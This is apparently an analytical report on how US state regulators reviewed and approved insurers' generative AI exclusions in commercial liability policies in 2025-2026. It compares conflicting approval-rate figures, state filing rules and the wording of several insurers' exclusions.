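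Maryland's filing exemption for larger customers covers fairly small businesses. An "exempt commercial policyholder" must pay at least $25,000 a year in property and casualty premiums for its commercial policies in the state. It must also meet two criteria from a list that includes annual sales above $5 million, net worth above $2.5 million and at least 25 full-time employees. A furniture company with 30 employees, $6 million in sales and $25,000 a year in those premiums would qualify. Its insurer could add an AI exclusion without filing it if the company certified its status and acknowledged in writing that the insurer had not filed the form. The commissioner can still demand a copy.

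#### When Maryland can refuse a form

Under section 11-208 (FindLaw, 2025), the commissioner disapproves a filing that "does not meet the requirements of this subtitle", and the notice of disapproval must specify how the filing fails. *Md. Code, Ins. §§ 11-201 and 11-202* (The SLIHCQ Database) states that the subtitle's purposes are to prevent excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory rates and to authorize and regulate cooperation among insurers. Neither these purposes nor sections 11-206 and 11-208 guarantee businesses a minimum amount of liability coverage.

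The commissioner can also act after the review period ends, but must first hold a hearing. An order at that stage sets the date the form stops being effective and does not affect policies issued before that date. The AI exclusion would therefore remain in any policy a business had already bought.

A customer or anyone else aggrieved by a filing, except the insurer that made it, may apply for a hearing, even before the form takes effect. If the application is in good faith and its grounds justify a hearing, the commissioner must hold one within 30 days. If the furniture company's insurer had to file the exclusion, the company could challenge it this way, but it would have to show that the filing broke the subtitle's requirements. Losing coverage for its chatbot would not be enough by itself.

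### Where the law does test coverage

Maryland's legislature included a test of whether a policy covers enough in its title 12 rules for life and health forms. Section 12-205, also in FindLaw's collection, repeats Florida's ambiguity ground almost word for word and adds much broader grounds. It prohibits a form without the coverage that the commissioner considers necessary for the "minimum needs of the insured", a benefit too small to be of "real economic value", and an inequitable provision that brings the policyholder no substantial benefit.

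If those rules applied to commercial liability, an official could ask whether a company that runs customer chatbots still had the coverage it needed after its insurer attached CG 40 48. The insurer would have to justify the exclusion's effect on coverage as well as its wording. Under the title 11 provisions, the official can ask what the exclusion means and whether the filing is complete, but has no similar test for the remaining coverage.

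Regulators might be able to object to an AI exclusion indirectly, through the premium. Connecticut allows its regulator to find a commercial rate excessive if it is "unreasonably high for the insurance provided". In Maryland, an insurer that files a proposed rate must show that the rate is not excessive. If an insurer excludes AI claims and keeps its old premium, a regulator could ask why less coverage costs the same. Insurers would answer that the old premium never included a charge for this risk. A regulator would need claims data to test that, and there is little of it so far. Even a successful objection would only lower the premium, without restoring the coverage.

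### States with firmer approval rules

New York is the usual example of stricter review. Section 2307 of its Insurance Law sets a 30-day prior approval rule, and its procedure is firmer than Florida's in that NAIC's chart lists no certified alternative, though Maryland's officials have more time. Rhode Island's procedure is firmer still. According to the chart, its director must approve a form before an insurer issues it, and the chart gives no deadline after which the form counts as approved. An insurer there could not start using an AI exclusion just because the regulator had not answered.

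The chart covers only differences in procedure. A state can require express approval but give its officials few grounds to refuse, so an insurer with a clear, lawful exclusion might wait longer in Rhode Island than in Florida and get the same result.

### What the departments tell insurers about AI

The Florida notice and the Maryland filing instructions do not mention AI exclusions. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Commercial Lines* page, which collects the state's filing guidance, has no item on AI either. It does list a notice on claims-made cyber insurance and guidelines for reviewing mold coverage in personal and commercial policies. Connecticut could publish similar review guidelines for AI.

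All three documents are general instructions, so they are poor evidence of how reviewers treat AI exclusions in practice. They also do not include any department's reasons for approving one. The individual filings are better evidence because they include the reviewer's objections and the insurer's replies.

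## How many filings were approved, and where?

US regulators approved nearly all the AI exclusions they ruled on in early 2026. Published figures for the share of all filed exclusions that regulators approved range from 41% to more than 80%, probably because analysts treated undecided filings differently.

### The 80% figure

The higher figure comes from The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*, which only subscribers can read. Most people know the article from secondhand accounts, which differ on whose requests the regulators approved.

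According to PYMNTS, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of "those requests". Read literally, that rate covers only these three insurance groups. CSIS attributes the requests to "subsidiaries of large insurers", which is a broader group but still leaves out smaller companies. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* cites PYMNTS but applies the rate to filings "across the industry", which PYMNTS did not report.

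The approval rate for the whole industry could differ greatly from the rate in Wolfe Research's sample. Seven insurers made over 60% of the AI exclusion filings in early 2026, according to the Insuraviews webinar that Big “I” reported on. Wolfe Research may not have analyzed exactly those seven. But if it did, and found that regulators had approved 80% of their filings, the industry-wide rate could be as low as 48%, if regulators approved none of the other filings, or as high as 88%, if they approved all of them.

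*AI 면책 조항 신청의 80% 이상이 승인됨*, an article in the Korean insurance newsletter 인포스 위클리, gives the fullest description of Wolfe's method, an analysis of thousands of regulatory filings. The newsletter is a second-hand source, and "thousands" could refer to the AI exclusions or to all the filings Wolfe searched for them. Insurance Business reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, did its own count and found that monthly filings supporting generative AI exclusions peaked at 413 in February 2026. Even at that pace, the whole industry would have made only about 3,700 such filings from August 2025 to the end of April 2026. So if Wolfe's analysis covered only large insurers, Wolfe more likely searched thousands of filings and found fewer exclusions.

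One possible but weak clue to the sample comes from AI Home Building's *Your Builder's Insurance Covers Fire, Flood, and Collapse*, which reports that the 18 largest US liability insurers have filed for AI exclusions, with approval rates between 80% and 100%. If those numbers come from Wolfe, "more than 80%" might be the lowest rate for any of the 18, and the average would be higher. But the site credits the numbers only to "industry filings", "state insurance filings" and a person named Joel Morales. It also describes CG 40 47, a one-page form, as four pages long.

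PYMNTS, CSIS and the Korean newsletter do not report how many AI exclusion requests there were, what period they cover, or how Wolfe treated filings still under review. It is also unclear what counts as one request, because an insurance group can file a form for several subsidiaries at once. American Zurich and its six sister companies did this in Mississippi, and an analyst could count that as one request or seven. The accounts also differ on the type of policy. PYMNTS refers to general liability and CSIS to "corporate insurance policies", while the newsletter adds professional liability and directors and officers insurance.

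April 23, 2026 is the date of the article, not of the approvals. The headline's present tense makes the two easy to confuse, and some retellings have put the approvals in April. PYMNTS reports that exclusions took effect as early as January, and according to the newsletter, Berkshire and Travelers had been filing since the previous autumn. To use an exclusion in January in a prior approval state, an insurer needed the regulator's approval, or for the review deadline to have passed, by then. Texas, for example, had accepted ISO's accompanying rule in October 2025.

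### The three states with the most approvals

Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the highest number of requests, but the press accounts do not give the numbers or each state's approval rate. A state can approve more exclusions than any other and still have a low approval rate, if it receives many more filings. The states and numbers in this example are invented:

| State | Filings received | Approved by April | Approval rate |
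|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| B | 40 | 39 | 98% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| All three | 170 | 139 | 82% |

State A approved the most exclusions but has the lowest approval rate, at 80% or less. The combined rate is still above 80%, like Wolfe's national figure. So that figure does not show that Florida, Connecticut or Maryland approved more than 80% of the exclusions it received.

Population does not explain which states approved the most filings. California and Texas, the two most populous states, are missing from the list. Florida ranks third in population, but Connecticut and Maryland are not in the top ten. The order may reflect how insurers file in each state and how quickly the state finishes its reviews. An insurer that relies on ISO's filing may leave no record of its own, so a state where more insurers file individually will show more approvals.

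States that review filings slowly will show fewer approvals. Alvarado and colleagues, writing for the consulting firm Milliman, found that California was slow to review home insurance filings. If it is as slow with business insurance, many AI exclusions that insurers filed there in February were still pending when The Information published its article.

The terms a state uses for outcomes may also affect its total. If Wolfe counted only filings marked "approved", the count would leave out filings of the same kind that a state marks "filed". If Wolfe counted both, Florida's total would include every form that an insurer certified itself. These explanations are guesses, but any of them could put a state near the top even if its officials were no more willing than others to accept AI exclusions.

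### The 41% figure

Insuraviews, which collects filings from all 50 states and the District of Columbia, reported a much lower approval rate. According to Big “I”'s account of the Insuraviews webinar, the presenters gave an approval rate of over 41% and a disapproval rate of less than 1%. Insuraviews analyzed more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed from January 1 to April 21, 2026, including 13,000 in January. It included endorsements and other changes to policy wording but left out filings about prices.

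Most of the 40,000 forms had nothing to do with AI. About 38% were exclusions, including those for war, human trafficking and PFAS. Big “I” lists exclusions for ten types of insurance, which add up to 13,858. The counts range from 5,498 for umbrella and excess policies to 178 for homeowners, with 2,389 for CGL policies. Trades Coverage found only 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions over a full year, so if its count is roughly right, the 13,858 cannot all be AI exclusions.

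The 41% and 1% rates, however, probably describe AI exclusions alone. Big “I” reports them in its discussion of generative AI, just before a comment that the definitions fail to separate a company's own AI tools from a vendor's. The presenter also said that disapprovals are usually much more common for "new introductions like this", a phrase that fits AI exclusions better than 40,000 assorted forms. But Big “I” does not say how many AI exclusions Insuraviews used to calculate the rates, so it is hard to judge how much a few filings could have changed them.

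A few insurers could have changed these figures. Liberty Mutual and AXA together made almost 28% of the filings. If either had submitted a large batch in mid-April, most states would not have ruled on it by April 21, and the national approval rate would have fallen even if no regulator had objected.

Press coverage is a poor guide to how many filings each insurer made. Big “I” names Liberty Mutual, Great American, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and CNA among the top filers, but not Chubb, which appears in The Information's headline. Chubb may have filed less than the others, or mostly in 2025, before Insuraviews' period began.

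The 40% share of generative AI exclusions that went to umbrella and excess policies matches those policies' share of exclusions on all subjects in Big "I"'s list (5,498 of 13,858), so it may be less informative about AI than it looks. AI exclusions may follow the general pattern, or somebody may have applied the overall share to AI by mistake.

### How both figures could be right

The presenters said regulators had approved "over" 41% of filings and disapproved "less than" 1%. Regulators had therefore ruled on about 42% of filings and approved slightly more than 97.6% of those.

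The other 58% of filings had some other status. Many were presumably pending. Insurers had probably withdrawn some, and some states had probably recorded a form without ruling on it. Big “I” does not give that breakdown, so the following example invents one. Suppose that of 100 filings, regulators approved 41, disapproved 1 and recorded 20 without a ruling, while insurers withdrew 9 and the remaining 29 were still pending. An analyst could calculate at least five approval rates from them:

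| Counted as approved | Out of | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | All filings | 41 of 100 = 41% |
| Approved or recorded | All filings | 61 of 100 = 61% |
| Approved | Approved, disapproved or withdrawn | 41 of 51 = 80% |
| Approved or recorded | All closed filings | 61 of 71 = 86% |
| Approved | Approved or disapproved | 41 of 42 = 98% |

Wolfe could therefore have found an approval rate above 80% in much the same filings for which Insuraviews found 41%, by leaving out pending filings, counting recorded forms as approvals, or both. Florida's place at the top of the list is only weak evidence that Wolfe counted recorded forms as approvals, because insurers there can either certify a form or ask for approval.

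Wolfe and Insuraviews may also have studied different insurers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the earlier calculation, seven insurers made 60% of the filings and had 80% of them approved, so the approval rate for the industry was at least 48%, which is still more than 41%.

The age of the filings could explain more of it. Berkshire and Travelers began filing in the autumn, so states had more time to finish reviewing their exclusions. If by April regulators had approved 98% of the exclusions filed in 2025 and 41% of those filed in 2026, just over two-thirds of Wolfe's sample would have to date from 2025 for the combined rate to reach 80%. That might be true of a few early filers but probably not of the industry as a whole, since Trades Coverage found that filings peaked in February.

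#### Pending filings

Ordinary waiting time could account for most of the undecided filings. If insurers had filed at an even pace over Insuraviews' 111-day period and every review had taken 64 days, regulators would have finished 42% of the filings by April 21. Insurers filed forms of all kinds somewhat faster in January than later. If AI exclusions followed the same pattern, reviews of about 69 days would give the same 42%. Nine or ten weeks is much longer than New York's 30-day deadline, but Maryland can take up to 60 working days. Some states were surely faster, so the remaining 58% probably includes some recorded or withdrawn forms.

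Pending filings are also likely to differ from finished ones, because objections take time to resolve. There are no published figures on this delay for AI exclusions, but there are some for rate filings, which set prices. The analytics firm ZestyAI studied 20,183 rate filings that states had approved in the 12 months to May 8, 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Regulator Objections Quantified*, 2026). Regulators had objected at least once to 44% of them, and approval times depended more on the state than on the type of insurance. Personal auto filings took 9 days without an objection and 52 days with one (Recamara, *44% of US rate filings draw a regulator objection, report finds*, 2026).

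Car insurance prices differ greatly from AI exclusions, and objections were less common for commercial property (34%) than for personal auto (51%). But if objections delay form filings similarly, the exclusions that regulators had ruled on by April 21 were disproportionately the easy ones, and the 97.6% overstates the eventual approval rate. ZestyAI's data cannot be used to measure the gap, because the firm looked only at filings that states ultimately approved.

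The final approval rate depends on the 58% of exclusions that were still undecided. It would be about 99% if regulators later approved all of them and 41% if they approved none. The rate will probably be much closer to 99%, because regulators had rarely refused an exclusion so far, but neither Wolfe's figure nor Insuraviews' is enough to establish that.

Regulators approved 80% of the requests in Wolfe's figure, and most of the other 20% were probably still pending, or the insurers had withdrawn them. The insurers in that figure made 60% of all filings, so if regulators had refused the full 20%, the national disapproval rate would have been at least 12%. Insuraviews found a rate of less than 1%.

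### What Trades Coverage counted

Trades Coverage used SERFF and Florida's I-File to count state-level records of generative AI exclusions. It found 4,078 by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025, but did not calculate an approval rate. The records came from 50 jurisdictions, an average of about 82 each, and 3,955 of them concern types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, including CGL, umbrella, small-business package and professional liability policies. Trades Coverage sells insurance and wrote its report for contractors, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the underlying filings are public.

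By the end of July, 2,369 of the records, or 58%, were in force. That share falls between Insuraviews' and Wolfe's approval rates but isn't comparable with them, because it counts exclusions in effect rather than exclusions approved. An exclusion that Connecticut approved in July with an effective date of October 1 would not be counted. An exclusion in Tennessee, where insurers can file after they start using a form, could be counted even though nobody had approved it. The number of approvals could therefore be higher or lower than 2,369. A form can also be in force without appearing in any customer's policy.

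Some filings probably produced several records, as might happen when an insurer files CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 together. The 4,078 records from August 2025, when insurers began filing ISO's forms, to July 2026 average 340 a month, and the busiest month had 413 filings. If each record came from a separate filing, the average month would have been 82% as busy as the peak, which seems too steady for filings that started from zero. If Wolfe counted filings and Trades Coverage counted forms, their totals would differ even for the same insurers and dates.

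Insuraviews' presenters thought insurers were filing early in the year to prepare for the major renewal cycles, which would explain the February peak. In July, McMullin told Jergler that she had seen insurers increasingly submit filings for the ISO exclusions. Going by Trades Coverage's numbers, the monthly pace seems to have peaked before then, although the total was still growing. McMullin was describing her own experience as a lawyer, and she may have seen more filings in July because more clients were asking about them.

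CSIS counts companies instead, reporting that more than 60 property and casualty insurance providers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. If "providers" means separately licensed companies, the number of independent groups could be much smaller, because a group like Berkshire Hathaway owns many insurers. Dividing Trades Coverage's 4,078 records by 60 gives about 68 per provider, which is plausible for a national insurer filing several forms in most states. The comparison is rough, though, because Trades Coverage also counted filings from 2025. The CSIS figure doesn't include outcomes, so it can't help decide between 41% and 80%.

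### Minnesota

Minnesota is the only state where Trades Coverage found no AI exclusion records. Insurance Business, which reported the count, does not explain why, and the explanations below are guesses.

Light filing rules do not explain Minnesota's lack of records well, because Massachusetts and South Dakota exempt business insurance from filing and Trades Coverage still found at least one record in each. Minnesota also does not seem to be slow with ISO's liability forms in general, since it was among the 48 jurisdictions where ISO could announce its other CGL revision within six weeks.

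Minnesota's insurance department may have refused the exclusions, but a refusal would normally leave a record, as would a withdrawal after an objection. A refusal would leave no trace only if officials discouraged insurers before they filed, or if Trades Coverage left unsuccessful filings out of its count.

A gap in the data seems more likely. Trades Coverage's search may have missed filings that Minnesota lists in an unusual way, or the state may not publish some filings until it has finished with them. Either way, the count would be zero no matter how many insurers had filed. Finding CG 40 47 in one of Minnesota's public filings would show that the zero is wrong.

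A business in Minnesota should not treat the zero as protection in the meantime, since the count leaves out surplus lines insurers there too.

Some accounts don't mention Minnesota's absence. LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, states that insurers "in all 50 states" have won approval to exclude AI. LaPorte is the chief marketing officer of Morphisec, a security company, and published the article on July 1. As of July 31, Trades Coverage had still found no records in Minnesota. LaPorte also cites unnamed industry estimates that insurers have adopted the ISO exclusions across "a large majority of new commercial forms". Three weeks after the article came out, even Verisk's Lam did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The estimate may be a misstatement of the 82% figure, which covers ISO forms of every kind.

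By the end of July 2026, insurers had filed at least one generative AI exclusion in 49 states and the District of Columbia, according to Trades Coverage's count. LaPorte's claim would still be unsupported if "50 states" were changed to "49 states", because Trades Coverage counted records, some of which may be pending, refused or merely recorded.

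## Why were filings approved, changed, refused or withdrawn?

State officials often have to give reasons for refusing a policy form, as in Connecticut and Maryland, but they rarely record why they approved one. Most of what the public knows about the reviews of AI exclusions therefore comes from insurers, brokers, lawyers and Insuraviews, the filing-data firm. These sources explain fairly well why insurers wanted the exclusions but offer much less evidence of why officials accepted nearly all those they ruled on.

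### What insurers told regulators

AIG told the Illinois insurance department that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that the possibility of events leading to claims would "likely increase over time". PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* quotes this from the Financial Times. AIG could have made the same forecast about other new technologies, and it is as much a reason to charge more as to exclude the risk.

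AIG also told the Financial Times that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions for the time being. An insurer may seek approval early because it usually has to wait for a policy to renew before adding an exclusion. If it filed only after its first large AI loss, it could spend months in review and then up to a year waiting for renewals.

Lyons (2026) warns in *Arising Out of AI?* that a miscalibrated AI vision system on a production line could pass an entire defective run before anyone noticed, leading to thousands of identical claims. Insurers have little loss history for pricing that risk. The example fits ISO's exclusions poorly, though, because they apply only to generative AI, and a camera that sorts good parts from bad does not obviously create content. A CGL policy also normally caps the total damages the insurer pays in a year, however many claims one factory causes.

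The worry is greater when one error affects many policyholders at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by The Decoder, said that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not thousands of claims caused by the same AI provider's mistake.

For example, suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $50,000 AI claim. It should expect 100 claims a year, costing $5 million, which it can cover by charging each business $500. If the claims are independent, there will nearly always be between 70 and 130 of them, costing $3.5 million to $6.5 million. But if all the businesses rely on the same AI model, and the claims arise only when that model fails, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other one. The average cost is the same, but a $500 million loss could bankrupt the insurer.

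Real businesses fall somewhere between these extremes. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the large models that businesses build on, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on how to insure AI agents. They recommend excluding losses that insurers can't yet handle, such as those from the failure of an upstream model provider, and explicitly covering other AI losses. That exclusion would be much narrower than CG 40 47, which also removes cover for one company's isolated mistake. The correlation argument is therefore a good reason for some AI exclusion but a weaker one for the exclusions that insurers actually filed. (An insurer might reply that the narrower version is harder to apply, since somebody would have to work out whether the provider or the customer was at fault.)

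Insurers also say they want clarity. Shawn Ram of the cyber insurer Coalition told Lerner, in *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, that relying on old wording can lead to silent AI exposures. But Coalition responded by adding AI to its cyber coverage, first through an endorsement in 2024 and then in its basic policy. An insurer that wants clarity about AI can therefore cover it explicitly instead of excluding it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 26 insurance products and exclusions, concludes that exclusions reduce ambiguity "by removing coverage rather than clarifying it".

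### Would insurers otherwise walk away?

Joe Lam of Verisk told Jergler that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". Businesses would then be left with no policy, which is worse than a policy that excludes AI. This argument is the most likely to persuade a regulator who cares about policyholders.

The argument applies only to customers that the insurer would otherwise turn down. Insurers sold liability policies without AI exclusions for years after chatbots became common, and AIG was still willing to do so after it filed. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (June 2026) reported that competition for customers in a softening casualty market was making insurers reluctant to exclude AI. Insurers that are afraid of annoying customers with an exclusion are unlikely to refuse to insure them at all.

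Insurers also have options other than excluding a risk or declining the customer. Jeff Kulikowski of Westfield Specialty told Lerner that his underwriters used to ask whether and how a business used AI, and now also ask which models it uses, why it chose them, and how it checks their output. Alana McMullin, the lawyer in Jergler's article, expects some insurers to cover the risk for an additional premium. Kara Higginbotham of Zurich North America thinks insurers usually don't need to change policy language to deal with AI, though she runs professional liability and cyber insurance, so she may not have had CGL policies in mind.

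Some evidence supports Lam's argument. PYMNTS reports that the insurer Mosaic covers some AI-enhanced software but has declined to insure risks from large language models because it finds their output too uncertain. The argument is strongest for a company whose only product is a chatbot. It might find no insurer willing to cover the chatbot, but with an exclusion it could still get coverage for other risks, such as a visitor tripping over a cable in its office. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus would probably have found an insurer anyway, so the exclusion just leaves it with less coverage.

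A state that approves CG 40 47 normally lets the insurer attach it to both companies' policies. A regulator who accepted Lam's argument could ask the insurer for an underwriting rule limiting the form to customers it would otherwise decline to insure. There is no sign so far that any state has asked for one.

Lam's argument would also be stronger if businesses could buy the missing coverage elsewhere. Insurance Business reports that Trades Coverage, the insurance marketplace that counted the filings, found no standalone product from an admitted insurer that replaces what contractors lose. Trout and colleagues concede that exclusions are "perhaps necessary" but object that the exclusions widen the coverage gap. They cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. The survey doesn't show that insurance would have changed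 the leaders' minds, and Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance.

### One claim under four wordings

The exclusions insurers filed differ a lot in how much coverage they remove. *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (Gale, 2025) examines how insurers were defining AI and generative AI and what the definitions meant for policyholders. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Frederick Mutual each took a different approach from ISO's.

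Berkley's exclusion, which National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints in full, has four parts. It removes claims arising out of:

- "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, including a chatbot's promises and the policyholder's failure to spot AI content made by somebody else;
- the policyholder's own statements about AI, such as a company's claims to investors;
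- violations of laws on AI;
- demands that the company investigate or respond to the risks of AI.

Berkley wrote this version for directors and officers, professional and fiduciary liability policies, so it would not affect the furniture company's CGL policy. Leung and colleagues list a separate Berkley exclusion for CGL and other policies, which also applies to the use, deployment or development of AI.

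Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that works out from its input "how to generate outputs", which may be decisions, predictions, recommendations or content. In the National Law Review article, the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth suggests that perhaps only the most sophisticated AI engineers could understand this definition. That is a little unfair to Berkley, which took most of the wording from a definition adopted in 2023 by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. But governments wrote the OECD definition to decide which systems to regulate, while a claims handler needs to decide whether a policy covers a specific loss, such as a broken chair.

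Suppose the furniture company inspects its chairs with a trained camera system, similar to the one in Lyons's example but smaller. The camera passes a chair with a cracked joint, and a customer falls and breaks her wrist. Without an AI exclusion, this is an ordinary Coverage A claim. The table shows how the claim might turn out if the insurer had attached each wording to the company's CGL policy.

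| Wording | What counts as AI | Is the chair claim excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, CG 40 47 | Systems that create content or responses | Probably not, unless a "pass" is a response |
| W. R. Berkley | Systems that infer predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Probably |
| Cincinnati Financial | A mixture of AI in general and generative AI | Depends on how the two parts fit together |
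| Frederick Mutual | AI, defined in terms of itself | Depends on the ordinary meaning of "AI" |

Berkley's exclusion easily applies to the camera because passing a chair is a decision. It would apply even if the camera belonged to a supplier, since it includes use "by any person or entity". The company could still argue that the crack caused the injury and the camera only failed to detect it. But lawyers at the firm Pillsbury, cited by MoneyGeek, say "arising out of" requires only a causal connection, so that argument may fail.

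Under a mixed definition such as Cincinnati's, the exclusion does not apply to the camera if the generative part limits the definition, but it probably does if that part is only an example of AI. Berkley's definition also mentions systems that produce synthetic content, but only as an example, because it introduces them with "including, without limitation".

A circular definition like Frederick Mutual's is about as useful to a court as no definition. When a policy doesn't define a term, courts normally turn to a dictionary or common usage, as Big “I” notes. Some dictionaries list visual perception among the abilities of AI, which would help the insurer. The furniture company would reply that courts read exclusions narrowly and that Frederick Mutual could have written a better one.

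These results for Cincinnati and Frederick Mutual are based on the type of definition and could be different under the full wording. Leung and colleagues note that state-by-state forms for some insurers, including these two, are not always public.

The differences between the four wordings would mostly disappear if an inspector had instead shown photographs of the chair to a chatbot and relied on its written opinion. The chatbot is AI under any of the definitions, so the insurer could try to deny the claim under all four. Verisk described its exclusion with the phrase "lasers out", according to National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*. The phrase fits the camera case, where CG 40 47 probably doesn't remove coverage, but not the chatbot case, where the company could lose its coverage because a trained inspector relied on one bad answer.

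Leung and colleagues tried to measure how much the exclusions differ in reach. Three people independently checked 55 kinds of AI threat, from false chatbot answers to poisoned training data, against public information about each exclusion. They found that Berkley's exclusion for directors and officers, professional and fiduciary policies removed cover for 39 of the 55, while ISO's forms removed it for only three. The gap is partly due to their rules. For ISO, they counted only threats that the published wording directly captures, and they expect ISO's forms to exclude more in practice. They also gave a score of three to a group of insurers that includes Cincinnati and Frederick Mutual, because the public summaries of those filings had too little detail to support a higher score.

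### The reported grounds for rejection

Big “I”, a trade association, reported that presenters from Insuraviews, a data vendor, gave four reasons why states had rejected AI exclusions: overly broad language, missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI, language removing the duty to defend, and conflicts with new state AI laws. No regulator has endorsed this summary, which does not name the states or insurers involved or give the number of rejections for each reason.

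Regulators probably refused fewer than about 15 filings nationwide during the period that Insuraviews studied. Trades Coverage counted at most 413 filings in any month, so insurers probably made no more than about 1,500 in that period, and the disapproval rate was below 1%. If "rejections" means only formal refusals, the four reasons might each rest on a handful of filings. But the presenters may also have counted objections that insurers later resolved, which would make the list more representative.

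A reviewer might object that Berkley's exclusion is too broad because it applies whenever anyone used AI, even if the policyholder didn't know. The presenters warned that some wording could produce "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". In a state like Florida, where breadth alone is not a ground for refusal, the reviewer would have to argue that a policyholder could not tell how much coverage was left.

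**Missing or inadequate definitions.** Reviewers have an obvious reason to object to a circular definition, but a successful objection might help the insurer more than the customer. If Frederick Mutual's definition is vague, the furniture company has a good chance of persuading a court that its camera isn't AI. If a reviewer makes the insurer replace the definition with one like Berkley's, the exclusion becomes clearer and the furniture company probably loses. The change would help the furniture company only if the new definition were also narrower, like ISO's.

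**Removing the duty to defend.** Big "I" reports that regulators often see exclusions that remove the duty to defend as an "overreach". A liability insurer must generally defend a lawsuit that might fall within the policy, and in most states it must defend the whole suit even if only part of it might be covered. Suppose a rival sues the furniture company because its chatbot and its printed catalog both said that the rival's beds failed their fire tests. Under CG 40 48, the insurer doesn't have to pay for what the chatbot said, but it would usually have to defend the entire suit because of the catalog. If the exclusion also removed the duty to defend any suit involving AI, the furniture company might have to pay its own lawyers to defend both claims. It could lose the insurer's defense even if the plaintiff mistakenly alleged that AI wrote a catalog that an employee had written.

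**Conflict with state AI laws** is the hardest reason to interpret. Most laws on AI regulate the companies that build or use it, and an exclusion doesn't stop those companies from obeying the law. Berkley's exclusion, for example, removes coverage for violations of AI laws, but the insured company must still comply and pay any penalty itself. A conflict is easier to imagine where a state requires insurance. If a state made the owner of a self-driving delivery van carry liability coverage, a policy that excluded every use of AI could leave the owner without the required coverage. Insuraviews' presenters may have meant something else, such as a state law that defines AI differently from the policy.

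### Individual refusals and changes

Searches of press coverage, legal commentary and research papers found no case of a named state refusing a named insurer's AI exclusion or making the insurer change it. Such cases may well exist in SERFF and I-File, which hold the filings and related correspondence.

Some jurisdictions had still not approved ISO's package in April 2026. This is the clearest sign of possible resistance to AI exclusions, but the package also contained other exclusions, including ones for assault and human trafficking, so the delay may have had nothing to do with AI.

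Changes are even harder to find than refusals because an amended filing usually ends in an approval. Some of the approvals in Wolfe's and Insuraviews' figures could therefore have followed a concession to the regulator, such as limiting an exclusion to generative AI. Identifying them would require comparing the first and last versions of each form.

Insuraviews' presenters did not rule out regulators demanding more specific language in future. They expect some insurers to use blanket exclusions and others to restore coverage for customers whose AI use is disclosed and auditable. A regulator who wanted to protect small businesses without refusing the exclusions outright could encourage insurers to restore coverage in this way.

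### Withdrawals for commercial reasons

At least one insurer withdrew its AI exclusions because brokers resisted them, according to the trade news outlet The Insurer.

Unlike a regulator, a broker can threaten that a client will buy from a competitor unless the insurer removes the exclusion, and it needs no legal ground to do so. The threat is more credible when insurers are competing for business, as they were in the softening market that Insurance Insider described. But it mainly helps customers whose brokers notice the exclusion and whose business the insurer wants to keep, so a small contractor with one cheap policy has little bargaining power.

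Brokers also have reason to object to broad exclusions. Hopkins, a commentator quoted by Insurance Day, thinks an insurer would struggle to apply them across all its policies, because AI often increases traditional risks, whereas cyberattacks created a new kind of risk. An insurer that excludes every use of AI removes part of the coverage for bad advice, faulty products and defamation that its customers bought the policies to get.

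Filing records don't reliably show who caused a withdrawal. An insurer may withdraw a pending filing because its brokers complained, because it expected a refusal, or because it found a mistake in the form, and all three can appear as "withdrawn". If an insurer stops using a form that a state has already approved, the public record may still show the approval.

This affects how to read Insuraviews' disapproval rate. Big “I” describes it as the rate of "out-and-out" disapproval, which suggests that it leaves out insurers that withdrew their filings after an objection letter. Those withdrawals would in effect be refusals. Without the letters, nobody can tell how many there were, or how many withdrawals were like the one The Insurer reported.

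### Do regulators see the exclusions as routine?

One of Insuraviews' presenters thought the approval rate was high because regulators saw the exclusions as "a standard risk management tool rather than a restriction of coverage".

She may be right about some of them, but the approvals are weak evidence that she is. An official could think CG 40 47 was a serious loss for small businesses and still have no legal ground to refuse it, and some forms may have cleared only because a deadline passed.

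Insurers' reuse of the same wording could also explain many of the approvals. The presenters found that the definitions in the filings align with ISO's, and they saw signs of "coordinated form development and ISO influence". A department that has approved ISO's definition would struggle to justify refusing the same words from another insurer, so dozens of approvals in one state might reflect a single decision about that definition.

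The reported grounds for rejection also fit poorly with the presenter's explanation. Regulators who call a term an "overreach" or say an exclusion is too broad are treating it as a restriction of coverage. They may see no contradiction in approving most exclusions anyway, since insurers commonly restrict coverage to manage risk.

Regulators do not seem to have wanted the exclusions either. Regulators and the Lloyd's insurance market in London pushed insurers to act on silent cyber coverage, and by 2020 Lloyd's required certain property contracts to either cover or exclude cyber losses explicitly. Hopkins told Insurance Day that this kind of pressure has been largely absent for AI. Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's and Britain's insurance regulator to set a date for ending silent AI coverage. They ask the NAIC only to encourage or require insurers to report data on AI coverage.

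Objection letters would test the presenter's view better than approval rates would. If reviewers thought the exclusions were routine, their letters should mostly be about file numbers, fees and missing documents. If they were worried about lost coverage but had no power to refuse the form, they would be more likely to ask for a narrower definition or a plainer notice to customers, and to approve the form even if the insurer did not make the change.

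## Is so high an approval rate unusual for a new exclusion?

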